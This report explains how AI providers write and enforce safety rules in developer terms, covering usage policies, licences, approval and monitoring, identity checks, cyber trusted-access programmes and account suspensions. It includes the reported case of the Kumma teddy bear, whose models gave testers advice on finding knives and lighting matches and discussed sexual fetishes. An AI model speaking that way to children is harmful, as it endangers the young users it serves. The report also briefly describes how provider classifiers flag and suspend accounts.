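# Safety Rules in AI and Robotics Developer Terms: Enforcement, Effectiveness and Gatekeeping

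## How a private safety rule reaches a developer

Companies that supply artificial intelligence models, robots or app stores, called providers in this report, set safety rules for the businesses that build on them. Providers write these rules into their platform terms, which are all the contracts, licences, usage policies and review guidelines that a developer must accept to build on a provider's product, for example by putting a language model inside a tutoring service or selling a program for the provider's robot. If a developer breaks the rules, the provider can refuse, limit or withdraw access.

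What a provider can enforce depends a good deal on what it gives developers. Through an API (application programming interface), a developer's software sends requests to a model on the provider's computers and gets results back, so the developer never holds the model. An SDK (software development kit) is code and tools that a company licenses to developers for writing programs for its product, such as a robot. With an open-weight model, the developer downloads the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and can run it without the provider's servers. App-store operators decide which finished programs customers can find and install. They inspect a program before listing it, and sometimes afterwards, in a process called app-store review.

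Most of the safety rules appear in an acceptable use policy, the part of the platform terms that lists forbidden and restricted uses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), which surveys 30 developers' policies, distinguishes these rules from the ones a company trains into a model. The policy governs what a person may do with the model, while the training governs how the model responds. The two can differ. Many developers train their models to answer politely without banning users from producing rude text. A user can also break the policy by making a forbidden request that the model then fulfills.

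### A contract where no statute applies

Unlike a statute, a platform's safety rules bind only those who agree to them, which developers do when they open an account. Business customers accepted OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023), an earlier version of its contract with them, by signing up. The contract included the company's usage policies and any other guidelines it might provide in writing, so customers had a contractual duty to follow rules posted on a web page without signing them separately.

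Private rules can cover conduct that no law forbids. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* in force since 20 November 2026 bans political campaigning and real-money gambling, both lawful in many countries. A developer who dislikes such a rule can ask for an exception, look for another supplier or go without. The provider can close the developer's account without a court order, leaving the developer to appeal or sue.

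Legislators have mostly left these rules to the companies. Klyman explains that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build the models into their own systems, but does not require providers to enforce the policies. The voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies did not cover enforcement either. China went further in July 2023, when it required providers of generative AI services to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or suspending service.

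A contract, unlike a statute, binds only those who agreed to it. A family that buys a talking toy has usually signed nothing with the company whose model produces the speech. Providers therefore use a pass-down duty, a term that requires a developer to impose the provider's rules on its own customers. OpenAI's *Service terms*, for instance, require a business that generates synthetic voices to tell listeners that the speech comes from AI, to get consent before reproducing a real person's voice, and to hold its own users to the same requirements.

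### One robot, five layers

In a hypothetical example, a robot maker sells a small talking robot for the home. The robot's speech comes from a language model that the maker accesses through a model provider's API. The maker also offers an SDK, which an outside developer uses to write a bedtime-story app. The app sends its requests through the robot maker's account. An app store lists the app, and a household with a six-year-old installs it.

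| Who | Rules they write | Breaches they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | API terms and acceptable use policy | Text that crosses its servers, but not the room or the robot's movements | Speech on every robot, by closing the maker's account |
| Robot maker | SDK licence, rules for apps, terms for owners | Device logs and app traffic, if it collects them, and complaints | One app, or any function that depends on its servers |
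| App developer | Terms for its own users, instructions to the model | Activity inside its own app | Its own app |
| App store operator | Review guidelines | Behaviour during review, and later reports from users | New downloads of the app |
| Household | Rules of the house | What the robot says and does in the home | Its own robot, by switching it off |

Suppose the story app tells the child where to look for matches and how to strike one. The household may hear it. The model provider has the text but doesn't know a child is listening, so a passage about striking matches looks unremarkable. If the provider closes the robot maker's account, it will disable every app on every robot, including those that broke no rule. The robot maker could remove only the bad app, but someone would have to tell it which one.

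In a similar case, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, had discussed sexual fetishes with the group's testers and given them advice on finding knives and lighting matches. *AI Toys Pose Growing Safety, Privacy, and Manipulation Risks* (Werner, 2025) dates the report to 13 November 2025. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it had cut off FoloToy, and FoloToy suspended sales of all its products, according to Futurism, a technology news site. OpenAI acted quickly, but on evidence that outsiders had gathered by testing the toy.

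The suspension could address only part of the problem, because FoloToy let customers choose among several models and closing an OpenAI account doesn't affect the others. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore attributes the sexual conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o but the advice about knives, pills and matches to a model from Mistral, a French company. FoloToy could also replace OpenAI's model. AFP found that the toymaker's website listed a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance, as the bear's new engine.

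About ten days after the suspension, the toys were back on sale and FoloToy's customer portal again offered OpenAI models. It is unclear whether OpenAI had let the company back. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had told PIRG the ban still stood, while FoloToy went on advertising GPT-5.1. The toymaker may have been making a false claim or may have opened a new account under another name, and a buyer looking at the bear had no way to find out which.

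### Before, during and after launch

A provider can apply its rules by requiring permission before launch, monitoring the product during use, and withdrawing access afterwards. *Best practices for deploying language models*, which OpenAI wrote in 2022 with two other model developers, Cohere and AI21 Labs, recommends approving applications before they go into production, limiting the rate of requests, filtering content, and monitoring for anomalous activity.

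Permission before launch is the only one of these controls that can prevent the first injury. It is slow, and the reviewer judges a description or demonstration that the developer may later change. Monitoring covers what people actually do. Providers use classifiers, automated systems that label requests or outputs as likely violations. These work at a scale no human reviewer could match, but they process text without its context. Withdrawal is quick and decisive, but it comes after the harm. It also cuts off customers who did nothing wrong from a product they paid for.

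A provider can enforce its rules directly only while it controls something the developer needs. An API provider can alter the model, add a filter or close an account without the developer's cooperation. Once a developer has downloaded a model's weights, the provider must rely on the licence and its right to sue. Klyman points out that the use restrictions in Responsible AI Licences, a family of licences for openly released models, had not yet been tested in court, and that few people have the job of enforcing them. He still expects such terms to have some effect, since most companies are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule even if nobody enforces it.

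Downloaded software falls in between. Under its service terms, OpenAI lets customers install certain code on their own machines, forbids them to modify or redistribute it, and requires them to delete every copy when the agreement ends. OpenAI relies on the customer to delete the copies, but it licenses the code only for use with its online services, which it can shut off itself. Similarly, if the robot in the example gets its speech and software updates from the maker's servers, the maker keeps some control over it after the sale. If everything runs inside the machine, the maker can do little more than ask for it back.

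### The GPT-3 approval period

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI opened a private test of an API for GPT-3, then its newest language model. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the model openly. Selling access would pay for research, and the models were too large and expensive for most firms to run. Misuse would also be easier to deal with through an API, because access to an openly released model "cannot be adjusted" if harmful applications turn up.

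At this stage, no application could go live without a production review, in which OpenAI asked how risky and open-ended the product was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to handle misuse. Open-endedness mattered a lot. A tool that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt was harder to get approved than one that kept to a topic, limited the length of outputs or had a person in the loop. By February 2021 the guidelines ruled out generators of tweets and Instagram posts. OpenAI approved chatbots for social conversation only occasionally, with "extremely strong controls", a phrase from the documentation of the time that a developer quoted in the forum thread *Safety guidance*.

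Developers found the system unpredictable. In another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, one developer complained that a rule change had disallowed the team's application halfway through development. A reply quoted OpenAI's list of dangers, which included physical injury if a developer connected the model to dangerous machinery. The developers answered that a character in a game poses no such danger, and that a ban on whole categories of chatbot ignored where the chatbot would appear.

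The best-known service harmed by such rules was Project December, a website that the game designer Jason Rohrer built in 2020. Visitors could talk to Samantha, a warm, flirtatious GPT-3 chatbot, or create their own chatbot by writing a short description. One man created a chatbot that imitated his dead fiancée. In July 2021, a newspaper article about him brought many visitors to the site, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead* reports that OpenAI instead told him to remove the custom chatbots, filter sensitive topics and install a tool to monitor users' conversations. In its email, OpenAI acknowledged that some users had found value in the service.

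Rohrer refused. He argued, in remarks quoted in Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée*, that his users were consenting adults and that a talk with a machine was "the most private conversation you can have". He announced the termination on 1 September 2021. Ten days later, Gadgets 360 reported, he alleged that OpenAI was searching all prompts for the name Samantha and closing any account that matched, though the only evidence for this is his own word. OpenAI's worry was reasonable, since strangers could make chatbots on the site that neither it nor Rohrer had seen. But the service had run in public for most of a year while review was mandatory, and OpenAI objected only after press coverage had made it famous.

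OpenAI then phased out the permission stage. On 18 November 2021 it removed the waitlist for developers in supported countries, citing models that followed instructions better and a free content filter, though it still reviewed applications before launch (OpenAI, 2021). OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) adds that the company had grown more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. It had stopped hundreds of actors, many of them doing things it had not predicted, such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. It had capped the length of outputs because it expected long pieces of disinformation, but a pilot study found that the cap had little effect on violations. These are OpenAI's own findings, and it did not estimate how much misuse it had missed. They do give a reason for moving effort from application forms to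 monitoring, because the forms had asked about the wrong dangers.

From 25 October 2022, developers could launch an application as soon as they had submitted it for review. On 9 November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register applications and switched to automated and manual monitoring. According to the company's explanation, which a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the change would be "more effective at preventing misuse" and would reduce friction for developers. The notice, as quoted there, included no figures to support the claim about misuse.

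When PIRG's testers later applied for developer access, in research the group published in 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, Landymore reports. Only Anthropic asked what they meant to build and whether it was for minors. On three of the platforms, the testers then built a chatbot that simulated a teddy bear, in under 15 minutes each. OpenAI's current policies again require prior approval for a few cases, including national security and law enforcement uses and services that give third parties direct access to its models, but toymakers don't need it.

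### Speed and self-interest

The case for leaving these rules to providers is that they see more of what passes through their models than any regulator does, and can act faster than most regulators could. OpenAI could see its length limit failing and change its approach, while a legislature would have needed a new round of drafting. It could also cut off a toymaker a day after a damaging report.

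The provider is also a business with a stake in each decision. OpenAI described the API from the start as a source of revenue. In September 2020, it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020) while it was still deciding which outside applications could go live. A company in this position is a gatekeeper because other businesses need its permission to reach a technology or its customers. It writes the rule, decides whether a developer has broken it and hears the appeal. OpenAI reserves the right to remove any GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that users build and share, at any time, for any reason and without notice.

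Self-interest gives a provider reason to ask few questions at sign-up, because it earns money from every developer it admits. It also gives the provider reason to suspend a developer quickly and publicly after a scandal, because the provider takes some of the blame. The Algorithmic Bridge asked whether OpenAI had shut down Project December for breaking the guidelines or for fear of bad press, and the same question applies to Kumma. In both cases the company acted after the publicity, which is consistent both with protecting its reputation and with enforcing its rules as soon as it learned of a breach.

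## What API terms and model licences require

A developer usually has to read several documents to find out what a provider forbids. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract for businesses that build on the company's Claude models, incorporates a usage policy, a list of supported regions and extra terms for particular services. Google's rules are more scattered. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the rules of five companies that make large language models (LLMs). They found that Google had one set of terms for the Gemini API, another for its APIs in general and a separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, and they had trouble telling which applied to what.

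The table below compares the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with two licences for downloadable models. Meta's licence for Llama 2, a 2023 language model, restricts how people may use the model. Klyman reports that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, use the same licence. Apache 2.0 is a general software licence with no use restrictions. Mistral chose it for its Mixtral-8x7B model, and xAI chose it for Grok-1.

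| Text | Date | Flat bans include | Sensitive uses | Duties concerning users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | 20 November 2026 | Weapons, real-money gambling, political campaigning | Licensed professional for tailored advice; human review of high-stakes actions | Not to deceive them or expose minors to harmful content |
| Anthropic's *Usage Policy* | 12 November 2026 | Weapons, sexually explicit content, decisions on arrest or sentencing | Review by a qualified person in 11 areas | To tell them they are dealing with AI |
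| Google, as Davidson and colleagues recorded it | November 2025 | Sexually explicit content, misinformation | Professional input for medical or legal advice | Not to pass off AI output as human work |
| Llama 2 licence, as Klyman recorded it | April 2024 | Weapons, operating heavy machinery | No unqualified medical, legal or financial advice | Not to let others use the model for banned purposes |
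| Apache 2.0 | 2004 | None | No conditions | None about use |

### Bans and their exceptions

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid weapons development, malicious hacking and the sexual exploitation of children. Their rules for lawful businesses differ more. Anthropic bans erotic chats, whereas OpenAI has no general ban on erotica for adults, though it bans sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything sexual involving minors. OpenAI still bans political campaigning, but Anthropic dropped its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting in November 2026, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). A campaign that wants to send honest, individually tailored letters could therefore build on Claude but not on OpenAI's models.

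Both companies also restrict the use of their outputs to train other models, a rule that protects their business as well as the public.

Providers can exempt trusted customers even from outright bans. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with government customers, and it lets vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for looser filters.

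### Conditions and safeguards

Anthropic attaches its most detailed conditions to "high-risk recommendations", which are advice or decisions about an individual in 11 areas, including medicine, credit, hiring and immigration. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before it reaches the individual or takes effect. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output and any licence the law requires. The individual must also be told that AI was involved. A business can skip the review for a few decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim in full, but a partial payment still requires review.

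OpenAI requires human review before a system automates high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, insurance and migration, but does not specify the reviewer's qualifications or powers. Anthropic requires the reviewer to be able to judge such decisions and overturn them. A clerk who clicks through automated loan refusals without that expertise and authority might satisfy OpenAI's wording but would not meet Anthropic's requirement.

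Disclosure and age rules differ in a similar way. Anthropic requires every consumer chatbot to tell people they are talking to AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface. OpenAI has a general ban on deceit and impersonation. OpenAI also lists outcomes that developers must avoid, such as promoting dangerous challenges or unhealthy diets to minors, while Anthropic refers developers of products for minors to separate guidelines. Davidson and colleagues note that OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13, while the other companies often require users to be 18.

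Most of these rules leave the engineering to the developer, but Anthropic's rules for machines are more specific. If a model controls equipment that could injure someone, and no human approves each action, a qualified person must be able to stop the equipment at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state when it loses its connection to Claude. A controller independent of the model must enforce any limits on speed or force.

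OpenAI gives some business customers a financial reason to keep safeguards on. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) examined 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools and found that OpenAI promises to cover certain legal claims over its models' outputs, but not if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant filtering or safety features.

### Responsibility for the developer's own customers

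Under Anthropic's commercial terms, developers and their users may use Claude only in line with the usage policy, and developers are responsible for all activity on their accounts. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, a business that gives people access through a Team or Enterprise plan must also tell them that the policy applies.

The developer also bears the financial risk. Suppose a user of the bedtime-story app breaks the usage policy, and someone harmed by the result sues Anthropic. The API account holder must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, except to the extent that Anthropic's own misconduct or breach caused the claim. The contract normally caps each side's liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, but the cap does not apply to this obligation. A developer who pays $200 a month would owe at most $2,400 for an ordinary breach of contract but could owe far more for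 a user's misuse.

Treude found that providers of the coding tools he studied give users both the rights to generated code and responsibility for its errors. Klyman argues that acceptable use policies generally shift responsibility from the company that built the technology to its users. He doubts that this changes how most individuals behave. Shifting responsibility to the user also makes little sense when someone in crisis asks a chatbot about self-harm, since the rule should protect that person.

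A duty to pass usage rules on to later users gets weaker as copies of an open-weight model spread. Meta's Llama 2 licence requires licensees not to "use, or allow others to use" the model for banned purposes, and to compensate Meta for third-party claims. Klyman cites an argument that Responsible AI Licences do not oblige a licensee to enforce their restrictions against the next recipient, and that the original developer cannot sue that recipient. A business that gets a modified model third-hand may never deal with the company that wrote the rules.

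### Changes to the rules

Providers can change API terms during a product's life. Changes to Anthropic's commercial terms can take effect 30 days after the company posts them, or immediately if it makes them in response to law. The current contract dates from 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a machine-generated summary on a site that tracks company policies. OpenAI lists 14 revisions of its usage policies between February 2021 and October 2026, and gave 30 days' notice of the latest.

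Anthropic described most of its 2026 changes as clarifications in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), but some of them alter what a developer has to do. Its earlier *Usage Policy update*, which accompanied the 2025 rules, limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see and exempted dealings between businesses. The 2026 policy has no such exemption and explicitly covers the screening and ranking of job applicants. A firm selling recruitment software to employers could reasonably have thought itself exempt in September 2026. It had 35 days, from the announcement on 8 October to 12 November, to ensure that its clients put a qualified reviewer in place. Rijo reports that Anthropic removed journalism from the high-risk list.

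A developer with a downloaded model has more stable terms. Apache 2.0 grants permission irrevocably, so the model's maker can't later withdraw it for existing copies. Meta can change its terms when it releases a new model. In July 2024, it let users train other models on the outputs of Llama 3.1, a use of outputs that the Llama 2 licence had not allowed.

### A medical-advice app under five texts

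A hypothetical app asks for a person's symptoms, names the most likely illness and recommends a medicine and dose. It answers within seconds, and no clinician sees the conversation.

The app would break Anthropic's policy. Diagnoses and dose recommendations count as high-risk, so a qualified clinician would have to review each answer before the patient saw it. The developer could hire clinicians and give up instant replies. It could instead limit the app to general information, or to explaining a diagnosis that a doctor has already made, because Anthropic exempts both. That boundary would be hard to keep in conversation. A patient who asks about an antibiotic's usual side effects needs only general information, but if the patient then asks whether the antibiotic caused a rash, answering means interpreting that patient's symptoms.

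OpenAI would also forbid the app as described, but its policy gives less guidance on how to redesign it. OpenAI bans tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", but does not define appropriate involvement. A doctor might have to approve every answer, or might only need to design the questions and check a sample of conversations. The developer must also avoid implying that the AI is a doctor. Davidson and colleagues found that OpenAI's service terms also describe the services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". Read literally, that wording makes it doubtful that OpenAI would allow even a version with a doctor involved.

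Davidson and colleagues point out that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, when it estimated that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare the same month. The researchers see a tension between these products and the companies' own terms, though it seems sharper for OpenAI. Anthropic promoted its product for work such as reviewing treatment authorisations and coordinating care, where a professional can check the output. OpenAI aimed its product directly at the public, but an outside developer who gave the public tailored medical advice would need to involve a licensed professional.

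Davidson and colleagues found no rule on professional advice in Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI, but did find one in its wider API terms. A developer who read only the policy, because its title seemed most relevant, could wrongly conclude that their app needed no professional.

The app would probably breach the Llama 2 licence as well. Klyman connects the licence's restrictions to a list of risks in Meta's technical report that includes unqualified medical advice. But the developer could run the model on its own computers, where Meta would not see the conversations. If the developer used a model licensed under Apache 2.0 instead, the licence would not prohibit the app, and only the law on medical practice and medical devices would restrict it.

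The same model can come with different rules depending on how developers access it. Klyman counted 38 restrictions in the terms for Mistral's API, but anyone could download the company's Mixtral-8x7B model under Apache 2.0 with none. Developers could therefore avoid the API restrictions by using the downloaded weights.

### Klyman's count of restrictions

In a 2024 study of how much policies vary, Klyman read the 30 developers' policies line by line and listed every distinct forbidden use, which produced 127 categories. He then gave each policy a 1 for every category it named in nearly identical words and a 0 for every other category. Anthropic had the most restrictions, with 69, followed by OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere with 46 each. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six.

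Misinformation and harassment were the most common categories, each appearing in 26 of the 30 policies. Only 21 policies mentioned harm to children or child sexual abuse material, eight mentioned medical advice and seven mentioned weapons. Klyman suggests that developers may care more about political and reputational risk than about the severity of harm. The counts are weak evidence for this because all 30 policies ban illegal content, which covers child sexual abuse material even when a policy doesn't mention it. The counts also reflect how much detail a company wrote down, and a short policy with a sweeping ban can be stricter than a long one.

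His stronger argument concerns companies that distribute other companies' models. Klyman compared policies by calculating the share of the 127 categories that two policies both restrict or both leave unrestricted. Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, offered models from Anthropic and six other developers, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six developers' policies on less than 60% of categories. Amazon would therefore have to run several enforcement systems or apply the strictest rule in each category to every model.

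The measure exaggerates agreement between short policies. The Technology Innovation Institute has six restrictions and Together, an American company, has seven. Their policies would agree on about 90% of categories even if they shared no restrictions, because both omit nearly all the categories. But differences in length do not fully explain Anthropic's low scores. If all 46 of Cohere's restrictions had also been among Anthropic's 69, the two policies would have agreed on 82% of categories.

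Klyman argues that this fragmentation could lead to misuse. Distributors struggle to enforce many policies at once, and people who use several models lose track of what each one allows. Developers also put less effort into training models to refuse requests that few policies forbid, so there is less data for building filters. This is plausible, but he did not measure whether misuse was more common where policies differed. Differing policies also help businesses with legitimate products, which can move to another provider if one company's rule is too strict.

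### What the rules mean for researchers

Davidson and colleagues collected the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek in November 2025. They listed Anthropic's clauses first, because these were the most extensive, then added any others they found in the other companies' terms. Anthropic's terms covered all 15 broad categories in the comparison, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's eight and xAI's seven. This ranking partly reflects the method, because the researchers took their categories from Anthropic and OpenAI. All five companies had rules on illegal activity, violence or hatred, child safety and abuse of the platform.

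Security researchers face some of the clearest obstacles. OpenAI required approval for national security and intelligence work, but Davidson and colleagues found no link to a procedure for requesting it. A university team with military funding might not know whether its project counted as such work. Independent researchers who test whether they can break a model's safeguards also need permission from the company whose model they are testing, because OpenAI's current policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and Anthropic's forbid jailbreaking without prior authorisation.

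Davidson and colleagues also worry that OpenAI's ban on predicting whether a person will commit a crime could hinder research on extremism. That concern may go too far, because the ban covers predictions based solely on personal traits or profiling. A study of what people post before an attack could fall outside it.

Social scientists often do things that look like misuse when a company does them, such as inferring emotions from text, classifying people by personality and sometimes misleading participants about whether they are talking to a human. Anthropic bans systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI's emotion rule covers only workplaces and schools, but OpenAI also forbids classifying individuals by social behaviour or personal traits. Anthropic's 2026 policy allows analysis that people have agreed to, and aggregated or anonymised analysis, as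 long as it isn't used for a prohibited purpose. A psychologist labelling the emotions in volunteers' diaries could point to their consent, but would still have to guess whether the labelling itself was a prohibited purpose.

The researchers propose a standard addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. Their study shows that the wording creates uncertainty, but not how much research it has prevented, because they examined only the companies' documents and interviewed no researchers.

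### Broad and precise wording

Some of this uncertainty comes from broad wording, which can cover harms that nobody has thought of yet but leaves developers unsure what is allowed. The Llama 2 licence forbids using the model to operate heavy machinery where there is a risk of death or injury, but it doesn't define heavy machinery. Klyman points out that a robotics company using Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into robot commands might be in breach. A cautious company would drop a harmless project that a less cautious one would continue.

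Precise wording gives developers clearer notice of what is banned but can leave some harms uncovered. Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women without their consent. Davidson and colleagues found that xAI's terms protected children but had no specific clause on such images of adults. Anthropic's much longer terms had no such clause either, although their general ban on sexually explicit content would have covered many of the images. Anthropic's current policy names non-consensual intimate imagery, including images made by AI.

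Anthropic combines both approaches in its bans, giving each a general heading followed by examples introduced by "including" or "includes". Under its commercial terms, "including" does not limit a list, so a developer cannot assume that an unlisted use is allowed. The examples still help. Anthropic had always prohibited networks of fake accounts and news sites, but had scattered the rules across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The 2026 version puts them in one place and specifically bans planting misleading content to influence the answers of search engines and AI systems.

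Anthropic instead uses a closed list of 11 areas for high-risk recommendations. A developer can check a product against the list and get a fairly clear answer, but the list has gaps. A chatbot that tells people how to repair a gas boiler falls outside all 11 areas, so no qualified person has to check its advice, even though a mistake could kill someone.

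## How providers grant, monitor and withdraw access

A hypothetical four-person firm in Belgium sells a chatbot that helps small companies find and fix weaknesses in their own websites. The chatbot uses an OpenAI model through the API and has about 2,000 users. OpenAI's usage policies allow such a product. But people who want to break into websites ask many of the same questions as people who want to protect them, and OpenAI has little besides the text of those questions to tell the two groups apart.

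### Country and ownership rules

The firm can open an account because Belgium is on OpenAI's list of supported countries. OpenAI treats any place not on the list as unsupported, and may block or suspend a developer who uses the API there or offers access to people there. The firm therefore has to watch where its own customers are. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, it also blocks customers whose payment method comes from an unsupported country. A customer in good standing may have trouble logging in while travelling in an unsupported country, and sometimes after returning home.

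Anthropic also restricts access by ownership. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars a company from using Claude, wherever it operates, if firms headquartered in an unsupported region, such as China, own more than half of it. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to improve rival models. The rule applies regardless of what the customer does, so it excludes a Chinese retailer's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore that wants help answering customer emails, just as it excludes a Chinese-owned military contractor.

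None of these rules requires a provider to know a user's nationality, which became a problem for Anthropic in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered it to block all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff, from using Fable 5, then its most capable public model, and the more restricted Mythos 5. *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after American businesses had been without it for more than two weeks.

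### Identity checks

OpenAI asks some customers to prove who they are before they can use certain models. Under its *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to supply its legal name, address, registration number and official documents. An individual needs a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie.

Each person can verify only one account or organisation, so if the small firm's Belgian owner has already used her passport for a personal account, a colleague may have to verify the business. In the forum thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a customer said he had verified his personal account and then could not verify his company, which was where he needed the newest models. A reply suggested using another ID or waiting 90 days, the limit at the time. Tier 5 is the highest of OpenAI's usage tiers, which let customers send more requests as they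 spend more, and even customers in that tier had to pass the identity check.

If a check fails, OpenAI won't manually override the result or explain the decision further. Customers keep their existing access, but they can retry or appeal only if their notice offers that option. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to collect and hold IDs and selfies. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, people who run out of attempts can ask Anthropic to review their case, which could help someone whose valid ID keeps failing an automated check.

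These checks cover the owner of the Belgian firm but not the 2,000 people who use its chatbot. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that customer checks are easier for large training runs, where an identifiable customer commits to a long job, than for APIs, which receive huge numbers of small, often automated requests. OpenAI leaves much of this work to developers. In *Safety best practices*, it recommends that they make users register and log in, and says that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further.

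### Trusted-access programmes

A trusted-access programme gives vetted customers capabilities that a provider withholds from others. OpenAI runs one for cybersecurity called Daybreak, with two levels. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red adds specialised models and covers penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Customers need further approval to use the most capable of these models, GPT-6 Cyber.

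Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for a plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Paying more doesn't guarantee admission. Approved customers still have to switch the programme on.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels. Defense Access is for defensive work and is open to individuals. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks and is open only to organisations, for up to 75 users each. These organisations must attest that they have controls such as background checks, company-controlled devices and logins that resist phishing. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, although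 high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

Neither programme fits the Belgian firm well, because both are mainly for customers who use the model themselves. OpenAI forbids Daybreak in customer-facing products and directs their makers to a separate partner scheme. For that scheme, OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* features established security companies such as Cisco and Check Point. Anthropic will consider services in which a firm's own staff use Claude for clients, and defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model, such as the Belgian firm's chatbot. Even if the firm vetted every user carefully, it might still have to work with the standard safeguards.

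### From a flagged request to a suspension

If one of the chatbot's users pastes in the address of a competitor's website and keeps asking for code to break into it, the model may refuse. Separately, OpenAI's automated systems look for suspicious activity across the firm's requests.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that the company rates High or Critical under its Preparedness Framework, a scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. It currently lists GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to a model if suspicious activity passes unspecified thresholds. Further requests then return the error code `cyber_policy`, which lets the customer's software distinguish a block by the cyber safeguards from an outage or an unpaid bill. A customer who wants access back before a seven-day period ends has to contact support.

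Customers of general models can face similar blocks. In its troubleshooting guide for Daybreak, OpenAI lists using a standard model as one reason for a cyber safety message. It warns that customers may see `cyber_policy` or that OpenAI may send their request to a fallback model.

The general procedure that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 is more gradual. A classifier sorts requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the risky requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. If OpenAI suspects an individual, it may first hold back the response while it runs more checks.

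Under the general procedure, the seven days give a developer time to find the offending user before losing access, but under the cyber procedure they appear to be the length of the suspension itself. OpenAI mentions human review and warnings in its cyber procedure only where it suspends a single user. A developer may therefore not get a week's notice before a cyber suspension.

### What a safety identifier does

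Requests from all the Belgian chatbot's users reach OpenAI through the firm's account, so OpenAI can suspend one user only if it can tell that user's requests from everyone else's. The firm can send a safety identifier, a label that stays the same for each end user, in the `safety_identifier` field. It can create the label by hashing the user's email address, which converts it into a string of characters that doesn't reveal the address. OpenAI can then tell that the same person sent 30 suspicious requests without learning that person's name.

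If the firm includes identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the person who asked for the attack code; otherwise, it may attribute the suspicious requests to the whole organisation and suspend all 2,000 users. The firm's only mistake would be leaving out a field that OpenAI recommends but doesn't require.

Developers can make the same mistake when they reach a model through an intermediary. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, warns that all requests without a user label share one identity per account, so one person's violation can block everyone on that account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar service that passes user labels to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Developers also have to send labels from every part of a product, because OpenAI doesn't carry them over between its APIs or sessions. A firm that adds an image tool, for example, must send them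 there as well.

In an older forum thread, *API Policy Violation Warning*, a developer whose app had thousands of users described receiving a warning about those users' conduct. The developer didn't check every message, because that would slow the app, and thought that finding and fixing the problem might take more than 14 days. The developer most feared losing their customised models. Another member suggested labelling users so that OpenAI might be less likely to block the whole account.

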